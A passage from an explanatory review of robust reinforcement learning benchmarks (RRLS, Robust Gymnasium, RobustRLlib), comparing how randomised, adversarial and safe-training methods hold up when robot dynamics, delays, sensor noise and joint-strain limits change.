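M2TD3, which optimises the worst case, had the better worst case on 13 of the 19 tasks, and randomisation, which optimises the average, had the better average on 13. On the other six tasks in each comparison, the method trained for that objective did worse than the other method. Apart from noise in the tests, this could not have happened if both algorithms had found the best policy for their objectives. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimising a worst case is generally less stable than optimising an average. That would explain the six tasks on which randomisation had the better worst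 case, but not the six on which M2TD3 had the better average.

*RRLS: Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on five robots with three uncertain parameters each. Every method was built on TD3 and trained for five million steps, with ten random seeds. Scores were scaled so that ordinary TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. Randomisation scored 0.52 in the worst case and 1.68 on average, so it improved on TD3 about half as much as M2TD3 did in the worst case and about 1.7 times as much on average.

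The adversarial method of Pinto and colleagues scored 0.33 in the worst case and −0.30 on average. Both scores were below those of randomisation, and the average was also below that of ordinary training. An action-robust method scored −0.58 on both measures, but it trains against disturbed actions, whereas these tests changed masses and friction. Results varied widely between seeds. In the worst-case comparison, the standard deviation for randomisation was 1.16, more than twice the gap between its score and M2TD3's.

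*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) replaces simultaneous training with a series of ordinary learning problems and separate searches for the worst parameters. On such tasks, a version that searches a grid beat M2TD3 on average, scoring 2.04 on a scale where M2TD3 again scores 1, though the method struggled on the ant. The grid is practical because there are so few parameters. With ten values each, three parameters give 1,000 combinations and ten give ten billion.

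### From changed masses to many kinds of disturbance

These comparisons change only physical parameters. The 2025 benchmark Robust Gymnasium covers more than 60 tasks and adds disturbances to observations, actions and rewards. In its tests, random noise quickly reduced the returns of ordinary PPO and SAC on the half-cheetah, especially when they had trained without it. Gu and colleagues also had a language model choose false observations for the simulated ant. Given a task description, the current state and the reward, the model produced disturbances that did more damage than uniform random noise.

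The benchmark provides less evidence about robust methods, because it covers only four, on two tasks or fewer for each kind of disturbance. One lost much of its return when gravity, wind or body shape changed. Of three tested on robot-arm tasks with altered scenes, ATLA was less robust than one designed to handle misleading correlations.

### Twenty algorithms in 220 conditions

The broadest comparison so far is RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026. Its main test covers six ordinary and fourteen robust algorithms on tasks involving walking robots, robot hands and arms, mazes and vehicles. Some algorithms learn by acting in a simulator, and others learn only from a fixed dataset. Each algorithm has its own training budget and is trained with five random seeds.

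After training, Chen and colleagues froze each policy and ran it for 20 episodes per condition. Half of the 220 conditions test algorithms that learn in a simulator, and half test algorithms that learn from data. Each condition changes one thing, such as gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction or wind. There are four levels of severity. For the walking robots, gravity changes by 10 per cent at the mildest level and 40 per cent at the most severe. On most tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert or other reference policy scores 100.

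The robust algorithms scored on average 10.3 points more than the ordinary ones at the mildest level of change, but only 5.1 points more at the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew, which tends to shrink a gap measured in points, so the robust methods may not have lost their relative advantage. In points, however, they offered the least protection under the most severe changes, when the agent needed it most.

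Some of the lead comes from the algorithms that the robust methods build on. Three offline methods that train with a generative model of the environment scored 9.8 points above the average ordinary algorithm, but only 2.5 points above the algorithm they extend (95 per cent interval −0.3 to 4.9). The gains were clearer for methods that alter the environment during training. Randomised SAC and the PPO version of Pinto and colleagues' method together averaged 6.6 points more than plain SAC and PPO (interval 3.8 to 9.6).

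On the walking robots, Chen and colleagues trained randomised SAC with gravity, body shape and motor strength varying by up to 10 per cent, the same three properties that the test changes. The mildest test level lies at the edge of this training range. The more severe levels lie outside it, so they are a fairer test of whether the method's robustness extends to new conditions.

### Single and combined disturbances

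A second test separates the kinds of disturbance, but only for the hopper. Randomised SAC did best when the dynamics changed and when actions or observations were delayed. ATLA with memory and the SA-Reg state-adversarial penalty did best when noise or attacks affected actions or observations.

Two of these four results fit what the methods train for, because randomised SAC never trained with delays and ATLA's adversary changes observations but not actions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method targets doesn't fully predict its strengths. The base algorithm may account for some of this, since SAC and other methods that reuse old experience generally did better than PPO-based ones on the walking robots.

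Chen and colleagues then combined several disturbances. For the hopper, they altered friction, masses and motor strength, and added pushes, motor noise and delayed actions. For a robot arm that pushes an object, they changed the dynamics, added sensor noise, made the control rate irregular and displaced the goal. They tested ATLA with SA-Reg, the strongest method that learns in a simulator, and RORL, the strongest that learns from data. RORL smooths its policy and value estimates around the recorded states. Both methods fell below half of their undisturbed score on both tasks.

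Changed dynamics lowered scores the most on each task. Delays alone lowered the hopper's score by about two-thirds, since a late correction can make it fall. Moving the goal lowered the arm's score by about a quarter. These results don't show how randomised SAC would have done in the combined test, although it scored highest under changed dynamics and delays, the two disturbances that hurt the hopper most. Some conditions were also extreme. The settings for the arm, taken from earlier work on robot transfer, let the masses of its links vary from 0.03 to 32 times their normal values.

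### High returns and broken limits

On two harder tasks, Chen and colleagues measured safety separately from performance. A Unitree G1 humanoid had to walk, and a Franka robot arm had to open a drawer without exceeding a limit on joint strain. They built all five methods on PPO and used three seeds.

On the humanoid task, the two policies with the highest average return under changed conditions stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes when actions arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. On the drawer task, randomised PPO opened the drawer in 99.6 per cent of episodes but exceeded the joint budget in every episode. SPiDR, a method for safe training, opened it equally often and kept within the budget in 84 per cent of episodes.

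This failure comes more from the objective than from randomisation. Randomised PPO maximised reward, and its training loss did not include the joint budget. SPiDR also randomises the dynamics, but it adds a constraint on joint strain and a penalty that grows as the sampled models predict more widely differing next states. Only SPiDR and RAMU, the other safe-training method in the comparison, did well on both measures in both tasks, and SPiDR was the more consistent of the two. A policy's return can therefore be robust even if the policy breaks a limit in every episode, when the reward leaves that limit out.

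Chen and colleagues also tested a model that had no robust training and controlled two robot arms using camera images and instructions. Changing gravity left it at 95 per cent of its normal performance, but blurring the images reduced it to 33 per cent. For robots that rely on cameras, an uncertainty set that contains only transition models may therefore omit the most damaging disturbance.

### Averages, budgets and network sizes

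Most of the disturbances in RobustRLlib are random or preset, and its scores are averages. A policy that scores 100 in nine conditions and 0 in the tenth has a higher average than one that scores 85 in all ten, despite its much lower worst case. The few adversarial tests use fixed rules to disturb the agent's actions and a search for the false observation that most changes its next action. Trained attackers can do much more damage, but their strength depends heavily on their settings, so ATLA's lead in the observation tests doesn't measure its robust value. Tanabe et al. and Zouitine et al. report the lowest return they found on a grid of parameters, but this only works for a few parameters that stay constant during an episode.

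Training lengths differ as well. In RobustRLlib's main comparison, methods based on SAC train for one million steps, most of those based on PPO for two million, and ATLA for about five million. Chen and colleagues kept ATLA's original settings, and point out that steps are a poor measure of computation, since two million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours on the walker while one million of SAC took 1.6. Still, ATLA had about two and a half times as many steps as ordinary PPO, so its lead may come partly from longer training. The humanoid and drawer tests avoid this problem by giving every method the same number of steps.

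None of the three benchmarks varies network size systematically. In RobustRLlib, PPO's networks for the walking robots have two hidden layers of 64 units and SAC's have two of 256, so comparing them changes both the algorithm and the network size. Even the humanoid's policy has only about 85,000 weights. To find out whether robust training falls further behind as networks grow, researchers would have to train the same methods at several sizes with matched computation and search equally hard for each policy's worst case.
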